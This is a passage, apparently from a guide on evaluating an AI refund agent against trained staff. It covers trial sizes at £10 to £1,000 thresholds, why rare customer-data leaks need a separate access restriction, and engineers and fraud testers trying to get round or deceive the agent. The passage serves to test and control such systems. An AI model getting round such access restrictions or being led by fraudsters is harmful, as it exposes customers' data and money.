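| £100 | 50 | 25 | 8,000 |
| £1,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 80,000 |

In each row, staff would make about 40 errors and the agent about 20. A shop with 2,000 requests a day could finish the largest trial in 80 days, plus the waiting period. It should start by sending the agent only a small share of requests while running an alarm test.

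Sending one customer's details to another is a different kind of harm and needs its own limit. If staff do this once in 20,000 requests, they will do it about four times in the largest trial. Even if staff made four such leaks and the agent made none, the agent would not pass the test, because four leaks would split that way one time in 16 between two equally risky groups. The shop should instead restrict the agent to the records of the customer who wrote in, and have engineers try to get round the restriction. Fraud testers should also work outside the random sample, and should have equal time to deceive the staff and the agent.

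If the agent passes all three rows, the shop can claim that this version is no riskier than its trained staff at the £10, £100 and £1,000 thresholds for ordinary refund requests. A trial with 8,000 requests in each group would support the claim only up to £100. If the agent failed only at £10, the shop could still seek approval under a second-order rule, because the scale is in pounds. None of these results would support a claim about data leaks, determined fraudsters, a fault that hits every copy on the same day, or a new task such as changing delivery addresses.
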